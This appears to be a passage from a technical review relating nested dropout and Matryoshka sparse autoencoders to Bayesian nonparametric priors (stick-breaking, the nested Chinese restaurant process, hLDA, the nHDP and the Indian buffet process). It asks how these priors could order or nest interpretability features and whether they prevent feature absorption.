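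*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extended nested dropout to sparse dictionaries with more latents than dimensions, and gave a recovery theorem under strict conditions. On synthetic data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the rank correlation between the learned and true orders was 0.73, compared with 0.12 for a Matryoshka SAE with five fixed groups. On Gemma-2-2B, the order was also more consistent between training runs, but the dictionary vectors matched less well on average, and only the earliest ones matched better.

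In practice, nested dropout also gives late latents very little training. With $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 latents, the last one is kept about 0.003% of the time. Rippel and colleagues' remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each early latent once it has converged and continues training the later ones. Wang and colleagues used unit sweeping on their synthetic data but not on language models.

### The cut as an unobserved variable

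To see the connection with Bayesian inference, suppose that each activation has a hidden cut $b$ and that only the first $b$ latents contribute to it. Let $p(b)$ be the prior over cuts. Given the cut, the activation is the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_b$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid b) = -\frac{\mathcal{L}_b(\mathbf{x})}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_b(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_b \rVert^2$$

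Hold the dictionary and the code fixed, so that $b$ is the only unknown. (A complete model would need a prior on the code too.) The probability of the activation is then an average over cuts. Take any other distribution $q(b)$, and multiply and divide by it:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \log \sum_b p(b)\,p(\mathbf{x} \mid b) = \log \sum_b q(b)\,\frac{p(b)\,p(\mathbf{x} \mid b)}{q(b)}$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

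$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid b)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from $p$ and is zero only when they are equal. Variational inference maximises this lower bound. The bound is exact when $q$ is the true posterior $p(b \mid \mathbf{x})$, and looser the further $q$ is from it.

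Now set $q$ equal to $p$ for every activation. The KL term disappears, and the bound becomes

$$\sum_b p(b) \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid b) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_b p(b)\,\mathcal{L}_b(\mathbf{x}) + \text{constant}.$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the prefix loss. A prefix-sampling distribution is therefore a prior, but the matching approximate posterior ignores the data, so a comma, a full stop and a Korean word all get the same distribution over cuts.

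Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, made this argument for ordinary dropout, with one random mask for the whole dataset in place of the cut. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, proved the version with a separate mask for each example, which is closer to the case here. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) derives a similar bound for noise that rescales units instead of switching them off.

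*Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (2017) obtains a tighter bound by drawing several masks per example and averaging their likelihoods before taking the logarithm. With five prefixes, the approximation is unnecessary because Matryoshka training already computes all five errors. It could add up the five likelihoods and get $\log p(\mathbf{x})$ exactly, with almost no extra computation. But a more accurate likelihood gives a worse ordering.

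### Why learning the cut removes the ordering

The simplest way to learn $p(b)$ is to train it with the same prefix loss as the dictionary. That loss is an average of the prefix errors weighted by $p(b)$, so training lowers it by moving all the weight to the prefix with the smallest error. This will be the full dictionary, since it has the most latents. In the punctuation example, the one-latent prefix has an average error of 0.04 and the full dictionary has none, so the loss is $0.04\,p(1)$, which is smallest when $p(1)$ is zero. The Matryoshka SAE is then an ordinary SAE, and its loss no longer discourages feature absorption.

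Nothing in the objective penalizes this collapse, because setting $q = p$ removed the KL term. Maeda learns the dropout rate by keeping the prior fixed and training a separate $q$, so the KL term stays in the objective. But if the whole dataset shares one mask, the KL term is counted once, while the reconstruction term grows with the number of examples. With the 500 million tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used, such a KL term would have almost no influence.

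Another option is to give each activation its own $q$. The best choice is the exact posterior:

$$q(b \mid \mathbf{x}) \;\propto\; p(b)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathcal{L}_b(\mathbf{x})}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

In an example with two latents, the input is a comma and each cut has a prior probability of 1/2. The one-latent prefix has an error of 1 if the punctuation latent fires and 2 if the comma latent has absorbed it. The full dictionary has an error of 0 in both cases. The table shows how much absorption adds to the loss on a comma, with log probabilities multiplied by $2\sigma^2$ to put them in units of squared error.

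| Assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Posterior probability of the one-latent prefix, without absorption | Cost of absorption when $q$ is the prior | Cost of absorption when $q$ is the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | effectively 0 | 0.5 | effectively 0 |

With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption lowers the penalty by 0.1 on each comma. When $q$ ignores the data, absorption raises the rest of the loss by 0.5, so it isn't worthwhile. When $q$ is the exact posterior and the noise variance is 0.1, the increase is only 0.001, so the SAE absorbs. The increase is small because the posterior almost rules out the short prefix as an explanation of the comma, so the quality of that prefix hardly affects the likelihood.

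The high dimension of activations has the same effect as small noise. Suppose an activation has 512 entries and $\sigma^2$ is the full dictionary's average squared error per entry. A prefix whose total error is 10% larger than the full dictionary's then has a log likelihood lower by $0.1 \times 512 / 2 \approx 26$, which makes it about $10^{11}$ times less probable. No reasonable prior over a few prefix lengths would make up for that. To give short prefixes a non-negligible probability, the designer would have to set the noise well above the SAE's actual error, which means tuning the noise by hand instead of the prefix lengths.

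The remaining option is to fix $p$ and set $q = p$, as Matryoshka training does. This still pushes early latents to be general, but someone has to choose $p$, and calling the prefix weights a prior doesn't determine what they should be.

Experiments on normalizing flows illustrate why the likelihood can't determine the order of latent dimensions. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns each input into a code of the same length and gives the input's exact probability. Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, added to the usual likelihood a nested-dropout loss that draws its cut point from a fixed geometric distribution. On three-dimensional synthetic data, one linear flow reached an average log likelihood of −0.804 both with and without the added loss. But the added loss reduced the error of reconstruction from one latent from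 0.32 to 0.037, as low as with principal components. Because the likelihood was the same for ordered and unordered codes, only the added loss could produce the order.

On images of clothing, Bekasov and Murray had to set the geometric distribution's parameter and the weight of the added loss. The parameter had little effect, but a larger weight clearly improved reconstruction from short prefixes. Ordering reduced the test log likelihood by about 4% in the main run. The reduction was smaller in four runs with similar settings, so part of the 4% may be variation between runs.

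### The infinite restricted Boltzmann machine

At least one earlier model did infer a cut from each input. A restricted Boltzmann machine models the joint probability of a layer of observed binary units, such as pixels, and a layer of hidden ones. It assigns an energy to each joint setting of the units, and lower energy means higher probability. *An Infinite Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Côté and Larochelle, 2015) orders the hidden units and adds a cut $z$. Only the first $z$ hidden units are used, and each adds an energy penalty. A large enough penalty keeps the sum over infinitely many cuts finite, so the model needs no maximum size and can add hidden units as it trains.

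On handwritten digits, the model grew to 1,208 hidden units and reached an average negative log likelihood of 85.65 (lower is better). Ordinary machines scored 86.50 with 500 hidden units and 85.03 with 2,000. On silhouettes of objects, the model did slightly worse than both, at 121.47 against 119.05 and 118.29. It found a reasonable size without a search, but it didn't fit either dataset better than the 2,000-unit machine.

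The inferred cuts also drift towards long prefixes, as in the calculation above. The posterior favoured cuts above 250 for all the digits that Côté and Larochelle plotted, but peaked at $z = 1$ for an image of random noise. Peng, Gao and Li (2017), in *On better training the infinite restricted Boltzmann machines*, worked out that if cuts below $M$ have almost no posterior probability, the first $M$ hidden units behave like those of an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine, and rearranging them changes nothing. So the cut barely orders the first 250 units on typical digits.

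Peng and colleagues didn't need the hidden units to be ordered. Because the order made the units learn slowly from left to right, they shuffled the units before each training step. Côté and Larochelle also point out that their model isn't formulated as a Bayesian one. Its prior over cuts is implicit in the energy function, and computing that prior is intractable.

### Variational nested dropout

Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Nested Dropout*, learn the cut while keeping the KL term. Their prior is a chain of Bernoulli variables, which are biased coin flips. The chain always keeps latent 1. If it keeps latent $k-1$, it keeps latent $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and once it drops a latent it drops all the later ones. The probability that the cut falls at $b$ is

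$$p(b) = (1-\pi_{b+1})\prod_{i=2}^{b}\pi_i.$$

If every $\pi_i$ equals $\rho$, this is the geometric distribution again.

Flipping the coins one at a time is slow, and gradients can't pass through a coin flip. The learned $q$ is therefore a different distribution, called the Downhill distribution. A sample starts as a softened one-hot vector, whose largest entry marks the cut. Subtracting the vector's running total from 1 gives a mask that descends from 1 to 0 around the cut. Lowering a temperature parameter makes the descent steeper until it becomes a hard cut. In the autoencoder version, the encoder computes the parameters of $q$ from the input, so different images can have codes of different lengths.

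The KL term stops $q$ from putting all its probability on the full code. For a network whose weights have spike-and-slab priors, Cui and colleagues show that this term includes a penalty proportional to the average cut, $\sum_b b\,q(b)$, if every kept weight adds the same amount. A longer prefix has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. But the strength of the penalty is another free choice. In the image classification experiments, Cui and colleagues multiplied the KL term by $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$ and exempted some groups of units from the cut (2 of 32 in one network, 8 of 32 in another). The prior also needs values for the $\pi_i$. The method replaces hand-chosen prefix lengths with a hand-chosen penalty per latent, although the lengths can then adapt to the data.

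They tested the autoencoder version on five image datasets. The baseline was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes. They trained a separate VAE for each code length, whereas they trained the model with a learned cut once, with 128 latents, and shortened its code afterwards. The reconstruction errors were:

| Dataset | VAE, 32 latents | Learned cut, first 32 | VAE, 128 latents | Learned cut, all 128 |
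|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 1.277 | 1.299 | 1.279 | 1.004 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.947 | 1.094 | 0.743 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 1.048 | 1.131 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| 3D Chairs | 1.360 | 0.661 | 1.380 | 0.618 |
| Chest X-ray | 1.517 | 0.856 | 1.529 | 0.832 |

Reconstruction was much better on chairs and X-rays, better on faces with the full code, and somewhat worse on CIFAR-10. With the full code, the generated images scored better than the VAE's on a standard measure of realism for all five datasets. The codes also went from coarse to fine, with short ones producing a blurred, generic face and longer ones adding details such as sunglasses or a beard.

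On the chairs, the error was 0.618 with 64, 96 or 128 latents, so the last 64 latents added nothing measurable and would be dead latents in an SAE. The penalty may have kept the cut from moving further along the code, or the chairs may be simple enough to need only 64 latents.

These results don't establish that learning the cut is better than fixing it. The image generation experiments had no baseline autoencoder with a fixed nested-dropout distribution. The classification experiments did include a network with fixed nested dropout, and the learned version was more accurate and better calibrated. But the learned version also treated the network's weights as random, which could account for some of the gain, and it took 14.9 hours to train instead of 5.6. No experiment used an overcomplete sparse dictionary or checked whether a general latent stays on when a specific one fires.

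### Cuts and stick-breaking

The Bernoulli chain is the stick-breaking construction in another form. Write $v_k = 1 - \pi_{k+1}$ for the probability of stopping at latent $k$ after reaching it. Then

$$p(b) = v_b \prod_{j=1}^{b-1}(1-v_j), \qquad P(\text{latent } k \text{ survives}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-v_j).$$

The first formula gives the cluster weights of a Dirichlet process, with cuts in place of clusters. The second gives the length of stick left after $k-1$ breaks. A geometric distribution results from breaking off the same fraction every time. If the fractions instead come from a Beta$(1,\alpha)$ distribution, the average survival probability is $\big(\alpha/(1+\alpha)\big)^{k-1}$, so a retention of 0.99 per latent corresponds to $\alpha = 99$. The Indian buffet process also has a stick-breaking form, but in it each latent switches on independently, given its own probability. Rippel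 and colleagues noted that the cut distribution could have infinite support, allowing a code of unbounded length "in the spirit of Bayesian nonparametric methods".

How quickly the stick shrinks matters a great deal in a large dictionary. The table compares a geometric distribution that keeps 99% of the remaining stick at each step with a Pareto distribution of shape 0.5, the shape Bussmann and colleagues used. The Pareto in the table has a minimum of 1 and is truncated at 65,536.

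| Latent | Survival, geometric | Survival, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.006 |

The geometric distribution always breaks off 1% of the remaining probability, while the Pareto breaks off about $1/(2k)$ of it at latent $k$, or 0.5% at latent 100. Under the geometric distribution, latent 1,000 would help reconstruct about one activation in 23,000, and latent 10,000 practically none. Under the Pareto, latent 1,000 would help reconstruct about one in 36, and latent 10,000 about one in 160. Bussmann and colleagues also included the full dictionary in every batch, so every latent received some training.

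A higher retention rate doesn't fix the geometric distribution's problem. For the last of 65,536 latents to survive 1% of the time, the rate would have to be about 0.99993. Latent 1,000 would then survive 93% of the time, so there would be little pressure to order the first thousand. A heavier-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto, can order the early latents and still reach the late ones.

### An order without parents

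Matryoshka training has no parent links between latents, and learning the cut doesn't add them, because a cut only ranks latents by index. Suppose "French text" is latent 2,500 and "comma" is latent 3,000. Any cut that keeps the comma latent also keeps the French one, although most tokens with one feature don't have the other. If we read the ordering as a tree, it is a single chain in which every earlier latent is an ancestor of every later one.

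A latent can also survive the cut without being active. A cut at 3,000 allows the punctuation latent to fire on a comma but doesn't require it to, so absorption remains possible.

Rippel and colleagues used ordered codes to build a binary tree for searching 80 million small images, in which images with the same first few code bits share a path. This tree groups images rather than latents, and every branch at a given depth tests the same latent. Rippel's group and Côté and Larochelle both named richer structures as future work, and Côté and Larochelle were already trying a tree of hidden units with a variable like $z$. In such a tree, the availability of the comma latent could depend on the punctuation latent above it but not on the French latent in another branch.

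## How does the nested Chinese restaurant process build a tree?

The nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) is a prior over trees in which each data point follows a path down from the root. A path that reaches a node also passes through every node above it, so this prior has the parent links that an ordered dictionary lacks. *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, 2003) introduced the nCRP to organise the topics of a document collection. The main models built on it therefore describe documents and words, and need some adaptation before they apply to activations.

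### A restaurant behind every table

The nested Chinese restaurant process is set in a city with infinitely many Chinese restaurants, one of which is the root. Every table in every restaurant has a card naming another restaurant, and no two cards name the same one, so the restaurants are the nodes of a tree. A tourist, who represents a data point, eats at the root restaurant on her first evening and chooses a table by the usual Chinese restaurant process rule. On the second evening she goes to the restaurant named on that table's card and chooses a table there by the same rule. She continues this way each evening, and the restaurants she visits form a path through the tree.

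Let $m_i$ be the number of earlier points that passed through node $i$, and $m_k$ the number that went on to its child $k$. A new point at node $i$ moves on with probabilities

$$P(\text{child } k) = \frac{m_k}{m_i + \gamma}, \qquad P(\text{new child}) = \frac{\gamma}{m_i+\gamma}.$$

This is the Chinese restaurant rule applied separately at each node, with the concentration parameter now written $\gamma$.

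Take a three-level tree with $\gamma = 1$ and four earlier points. Three of them went to branch A and one to branch B. Inside A, two went to node A1 and one to A2, and the point in B went to B1. The fifth point chooses a branch and then a node inside it:

| Path of the fifth point | Branch | Node | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A1 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.30 |
| A, then A2 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.15 |
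| A, then a new node | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.15 |
| B, then B1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| B, then a new node | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| a new branch and a new node | 1/5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The most popular path has a probability of 0.3. The chance of creating a new node somewhere is 0.45, compared with 0.2 for a new table in a single restaurant, so deeper levels gain nodes faster. With $\gamma = 1$, eight billion points would fill about 23 tables in a single restaurant, which lead to about 270 nodes at the third level and 2,150 at the fourth. The set of paths is exchangeable, like the seating in a single restaurant.

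### Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation

The nCRP generates paths but not data. To model text, Blei and colleagues combined it with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model in which a topic is a probability distribution over words and each document mixes several topics in its own proportions. In LDA the topics have no relation to one another. Hierarchical LDA (hLDA) puts one topic at each node of the tree and generates a collection in these steps:

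1. For each node, draw a topic from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. Its parameter $\eta$ controls how many words share a topic's probability.
2. For each document, draw a path $c$ from the nCRP.
3. For each document, draw proportions $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ over the levels of its path.
4. For each word, pick a level at random using these proportions, then draw the word from the topic at that level.

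The probability of word $w$ in a document is therefore

$$P(w) = \sum_{\ell} \theta_\ell \, \beta_{c_\ell}(w),$$

where $\beta_{c_\ell}$ is the topic at level $\ell$ of the document's path. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with the abstract of a computer science paper on the maximum-flow problem. In the fitted model, "the" and "method" come from the root, "algorithm" and "paths" from the second level, and "vertex" and "graph" from the third.

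Ordinary LDA and the Dirichlet process mixture are both special cases of hLDA, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*. If the tree is a single chain, every document uses the same topics, so hLDA reduces to LDA. If the tree has two levels and documents hardly use the root, hLDA becomes a Dirichlet process mixture in which each document belongs to one cluster.

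To fit the model, we infer each document's path from its words. The posterior probability of a path is proportional to its nCRP probability times the probability of the document's words given that path. In the example above, the path through A1 is three times as probable as the path through B1 before we see the document. If the document's words are 100 times more probable under B1, the posterior odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of B1. A document with a hundred words, or an activation with hundreds of entries, can easily produce likelihood ratios far larger than 100. For most points, the popularity counts will probably matter less than the restriction to a single path.

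### Why general words end up near the root

hLDA places general words near the root without defining "general". Every document's path includes the root, while only some paths include any particular node below it, so the root topic is most useful if it covers words that appear in all the documents.

To see the size of the effect, suppose half the documents are about databases and half about networks. Each document has ten words. Five are "the", and the other five are "query" in the database documents and "packet" in the network documents. The tree has two levels, and each document draws half its words from each level on average. The table compares three ways to place the words.

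| Root topic | Topics below the root | Relative probability of a document |
|---|---|---|
| the | "query" in one, "packet" in the other | 1 |
| the | "the" and "query" in one, "the" and "packet" in the other | 0.24 |
| "query" and "packet" | "the" | 0.03 |

In the first arrangement, every word has probability 1/2. In the third, the root divides its probability between "query" and "packet", although each document uses only one of them. Those five words therefore drop to 1/4 each, which makes the document 32 times less probable.

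The second arrangement resembles feature absorption, since the specific topics hold their own copies of the general word. Its likelihood is lower here only because the level proportions are fixed. If a document could draw all its words from the lower level, the second arrangement would also give every word a probability of 1/2, and the two arrangements would have the same likelihood. So hLDA needs a prior on the level proportions that keeps documents using the upper levels. Blei and colleagues note that holding documents more strictly to these proportions leads to more interpretable trees.

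When this works, the root topic in hLDA can hold all the function words and its descendants none. In ordinary hierarchical clustering, an inner node averages the data below it and so shares many of its top words with its children. Interpretability researchers want a code with the same separation as hLDA, with the punctuation direction $\mathbf{g}$ in one dictionary vector and the comma direction $\mathbf{s}$ in another.

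### What sets the breadth and depth of the tree

The version of hLDA with unlimited depth draws the level proportions by stick-breaking. Each broken fraction has a Beta$(m\pi, (1-m)\pi)$ distribution, which has mean $m$ and varies less when $\pi$ is larger. Level $\ell$ then gets an average share of $m(1-m)^{\ell-1}$. With $m = 0.5$, the top three levels supply 87.5% of the words. With $m = 0.1$ they supply only 27%, so documents use much longer stretches of their paths. Together with $\gamma$ and $\eta$, that makes four settings:

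| Setting | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | documents open new branches more often, so the tree is wider |
| $\eta$ | each topic covers more words, so fewer topics are needed |
| $m$ | more words come from general levels, so the tree is effectively shallower |
| $\pi$ | all documents keep closer to the same level proportions |

Blei and colleagues give $m = 0.5$ and $\pi = 100$ as examples of large values in the 2010 journal version of their paper. With these values, the share of words drawn from the root typically differs from one half by about five percentage points.

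These settings are free choices, much like Matryoshka prefix lengths. To produce readable trees, Blei and colleagues fixed the depth at three levels, set $\eta$ by hand to 2, 1 and 0.5 from top to bottom, and lowered $\gamma$ for their largest collection to keep its tree to a reasonable size. They also show how to infer all four settings from the data by giving each a prior. On the same 536 abstracts, the model with hand-set values found 25 topics, while the version with inferred settings and unlimited depth found about 140.

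Inferring $\gamma$ avoids the collapse caused by learning a distribution over prefixes from the prefix loss. The model averages over every topic a new node might have had, so an extra node has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the uncertainty about its topic. The data can therefore favour a smaller tree, though not necessarily the one a person would draw.

### Nested sticks and a version for vectors

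The nCRP also has a stick-breaking form. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Inference for the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, start with a stick of length one at the root and break it into infinitely many pieces, one for each child. They then break each child's piece among its own children, and so on down to level $L$. Number the children of each node 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write $v_{c_2 \cdots c_\ell}$ for the fraction broken off for the node reached by choices $c_2, \dots, c_\ell$. The probability of a path is then

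$$P(c) = \prod_{\ell=2}^{L} \Big[ v_{c_2 \cdots c_\ell} \prod_{j < c_\ell} \big(1 - v_{c_2 \cdots c_{\ell-1} j}\big) \Big],$$

where each $v$ is an independent draw from Beta$(1,\gamma)$. If the root's first two fractions are 0.5 and 0.4, its first two children get 0.5 and 0.2. If the first child's fractions are 0.6 and 0.5, its children get 0.3 and 0.1. The pieces below a node always add up to the length of that node's own piece. As with a single restaurant, averaging over the breaks gives back the seating probabilities.

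Stick-breaking also orders siblings, since earlier siblings tend to be larger. Horiguchi, Chan and Ma (2023), in *A tree perspective on stick-breaking models in covariate-dependent mixtures*, trace this order to the way the stick breaks. Each break sets one piece aside and leaves the other to be broken again, which amounts to a binary tree that grows on only one side. The order of siblings therefore comes from the construction, and only depth in an nCRP tree runs from general to specific.

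Wang and Blei also describe a version for continuous data, which is the closest of these models to an SAE. Each node holds a vector instead of a topic, and a data point is a weighted sum of the vectors on its path plus Gaussian noise. In SAE notation,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} z_\ell \, \mathbf{d}_{c_\ell}.$$

Each path is a small principal component model, and paths share vectors where they overlap. Wang and Blei fitted this model to handwritten digits. *Nonparametric Variational Auto-encoders for Hierarchical Representation Learning* (2017) uses the same nested stick-breaking construction as a prior on an autoencoder's codes.

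For a comma, the path would run from the root through the punctuation node to the comma node, and the sum would contain both $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$. The path makes the punctuation vector available, but its weight can still be close to zero if the comma node's vector is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Leaving out constants, the negative log prior is $(1^2+1^2)/2 = 1$ for the faithful code, which has two weights of 1, and $1/2$ for the absorbing code. If we compare the two solutions by their most probable codes, the prior therefore still favors absorption, as the L1 penalty does. A tree of paths needs something like hLDA's strict level proportions to keep general features from being absorbed.

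### Letting a document use many branches

Restricting each document to one path causes problems whenever two subjects overlap without one containing the other. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a news article about an injured player and a medical journal article about a sports injury. Both articles need sports and medical words. The nCRP can create a mixed sports-and-medicine topic, or it can put copies of the medical topic under sports and the sports topic under medicine. Either way, the same words are learned in several parts of the tree, with less data for each.

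For activations, the copying would be severe. If ten languages, ten kinds of document and ten punctuation marks occur in every combination, a single-path tree that splits by language, then document, then punctuation needs $10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$ nodes below the root, and 100 of them represent the comma. Three separate branches would need 33 nodes, including one to head each branch. The prior forces this feature splitting, so no amount of data would remove it.

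Only some newer topic models let a document follow more than one path. *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models* (2024) still gives each document one path. *A Multifacet Hierarchical Sentiment-Topic Model with Application to Multi-Brand Online Review Analysis* (2025) gives each sentence its own path, so a review can have several.

Paisley and colleagues go further and let every word follow its own path. If all words drew their paths from one shared distribution, though, every document would have the same mix of topics. Each document therefore needs its own distribution over a common tree, and the hierarchical Dirichlet process provides one. It uses one Dirichlet process draw as the base distribution for others. At each node of the global tree, let $G$ be the distribution over children. Document $d$ draws its own version,

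$$G_d \sim \mathrm{DP}(\beta G),$$

which has the same children but different weights. Suppose 50% of the global weight at the root goes to sports. Each document's weight on sports then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/(\beta+1)}$. With $\beta = 100$ that is five percentage points, so all documents look much alike. With $\beta = 1$ it is 35 points, so most documents lean strongly towards a few branches. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each document puts all its weight on one child at every node, and the model becomes the nCRP again.

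The result is the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP). A word starts at the root and moves down through the document's own version of the tree. At each node $i$ below the root it stops with probability $U_{d,i}$, which the document draws from a Beta distribution, and otherwise continues to a child. The probability that a word uses the topic at a given node is

$$P(\text{node}) = \big[\text{product of the branch weights leading to it}\big] \times U_{d,\text{node}} \prod_{\text{ancestors } a} (1 - U_{d,a}),$$

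where the ancestors exclude the root. Suppose the article about the injured player gives sports a weight of 0.6 and medicine 0.3. Words stop at sports with probability 0.4, and 70% of those that continue go to basketball, where half of them stop. The general sports topic then generates $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ of the words, and basketball generates $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 12.6\%$. If half the words that reach medicine stop there, the general medical topic adds another 15%. The article uses both subjects, and the tree needs only one copy of each.

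On news articles, a three-level tree of this kind used about 12 topics per document, whereas an nCRP of the same depth would allow three. To fit the model, Paisley and colleagues first choose a small subtree for each document, adding a node only if its parent is already included. That subtree satisfies the nesting condition for coarse-to-fine features. But a document can include the sports node and assign it almost no words, because $U$ at that node can be arbitrarily close to zero.

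### Tree-structured stick-breaking

In hLDA the path and the level are separate choices, and a fixed-depth tree sends every document all the way to a leaf. Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan (2010), in *Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data*, combine the two choices so that a data point can stop anywhere. They alternate two kinds of break. At each node, a fraction $\nu$ of the stick stays with the node itself and the rest goes to its children. A second stick-breaking process divides that remainder among the children, giving child $n$ a share $\varphi_n$. For a node $n_j$ at depth $j$, reached from the root $n_0$ through $n_1, n_2$ and so on, the weight is

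$$w_{n_j} = \nu_{n_j} \prod_{i=0}^{j-1} (1-\nu_{n_i})\,\varphi_{n_{i+1}}.$$

If the root keeps 0.2 of the stick and its first child gets half of the rest, that child and its descendants have 0.4 to divide. If the child keeps half of this, its own weight is 0.2 and its descendants share the other 0.2. The formula has the same form as the nHDP's, but here the whole dataset shares one set of weights, and each data point is assigned to one node.

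There is a restaurant version too. Suppose $N$ earlier points stopped at a node and $M$ passed through it to its descendants. A new point that reaches the node stops there with probability

$$\frac{N+1}{N+M+\alpha+1}.$$

A point that doesn't stop at a node chooses a child by the Chinese restaurant rule with concentration $\gamma$. If two points stopped at the punctuation node, three continued past it, and $\alpha = 1$, the next point to reach the node stops there with probability 3/7. A punctuation mark with no more specific feature can therefore stay at "punctuation", whereas in an nCRP of fixed depth it would have to continue to a leaf.

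*Inferring clonal evolution of tumors from single nucleotide somatic mutations* (2012) explains that $\alpha$ controls the height of the tree and $\gamma$ its width. It uses the process to group mutations into a family tree of cancer cells, where inner nodes can hold mutations of their own. Adams and colleagues let the height parameter shrink with depth, setting $\alpha = \alpha_0 \lambda^j$ at depth $j$, so that points become more likely to stop as they go down. With $\alpha_0 = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the average share of points at depths 0 to 5 is 9%, 15%, 22%, 24%, 18% and 9%. With $\lambda = 1$, the root would always have the largest average share. The depth has no fixed limit, but $\alpha_0$ and $\lambda$ still determine where most points will probably sit, unless the data provide evidence for other depths. Nodes can also be empty, as *Hierarchical Data Generator based on Tree-Structured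 Stick Breaking Process* (2016) notes in describing how to generate test data with a known tree.

Adams and colleagues applied the process to the output of a neural network, an early precedent for modelling activations. They fitted a tree to 50,000 small images, each described by 256 binary features from a network trained for image retrieval. Each node in the tree held a 256-dimensional parameter vector. The upper levels separated images by broad differences in colour, and the lower levels by texture and shape.

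In that model, each child's vector is a noisy copy of its parent's. This suits clustering, but hLDA does the opposite and divides content among the nodes on a path. Here, the model reconstructs a comma assigned to the comma node from that node's vector alone, so the vector has to contain both $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$. The comma node lies below the punctuation node in the tree, but the punctuation vector contributes nothing directly to the reconstruction. If the nodes were SAE latents, this would be full absorption.

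### Forty features on one token

A path through a tree three or four levels deep provides three or four features, while a typical SAE uses about forty latents per token. Making the tree forty levels deep wouldn't help, because each feature on a path would have to be a special case of the one above it, and a token can have unrelated features such as "comma" and "French". In a three-level tree with a shared root, each additional path adds at most two new nodes, so a token with forty active nodes needs at least twenty paths.

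Tree-structured stick-breaking still assigns each token to a single node, so it doesn't address this problem. It does remove the depth limit and let general tokens stop at internal nodes.

The nHDP helps because it lets one object use many branches of a shared tree without copying them. Applying it to activations means deciding what counts as a document and a word. If a passage of text is the document and its tokens are the words, each token still ends up at a single node. If each token is a document, it can use many nodes, but its activation is one vector that isn't divided into words. The natural change is to replace the draws of words with a weighted sum of node vectors, as Wang and Blei do for a single path.

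The weights would still be wrong for features. In the nHDP they are proportions that sum to one, so a stronger "French" feature leaves less for "comma", even though a token can have both at full strength. Every reachable node also has some positive weight, so the prior doesn't specify which features are off. And a general node can have almost no weight while the specific node below it has a lot, so absorption is still possible. To rule it out, the prior would need a separate on/off variable for each node, with a child allowed to be on only when its parent is.

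## Which priors let several features be active at once and still form a hierarchy?

The Indian buffet process (IBP) gives each data point a separate on/off switch for every feature, unlike tree priors built from paths. The basic IBP has no hierarchy, so the switch for "comma" is independent of the switch for "punctuation mark". Several later models add a hierarchy over groups of data, individual data points, dictionary vectors, or the switches themselves. The hierarchy has to act on the switches to keep a general feature on whenever a specific one is on.

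### The buffet

Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe a restaurant with infinitely many dishes laid out in a line. Customers are data points and dishes are features. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$. The $i$th customer then does two things:

1. She takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability $m_k/i$, where $m_k$ is the number of them who took dish $k$.
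2. She tries some new dishes, their number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha/i$.

In one simulated run with $\alpha = 10$, the first customer took 17 dishes. The second took 7 of those and 3 new ones, and the third took 8 of the 20 dishes already tried and 2 new ones. The result is a binary matrix with a row for each customer and a column for each dish.

Customers are more likely to take popular dishes, just as they are more likely to join popular tables in the Chinese restaurant process, but each customer can take several dishes. If we ignore the order of the columns, the distribution is exchangeable, so any customer can be treated as the first and takes $\alpha$ dishes on average. For activations, this means $\alpha$ is the expected number of active features per input (L0) under the prior.

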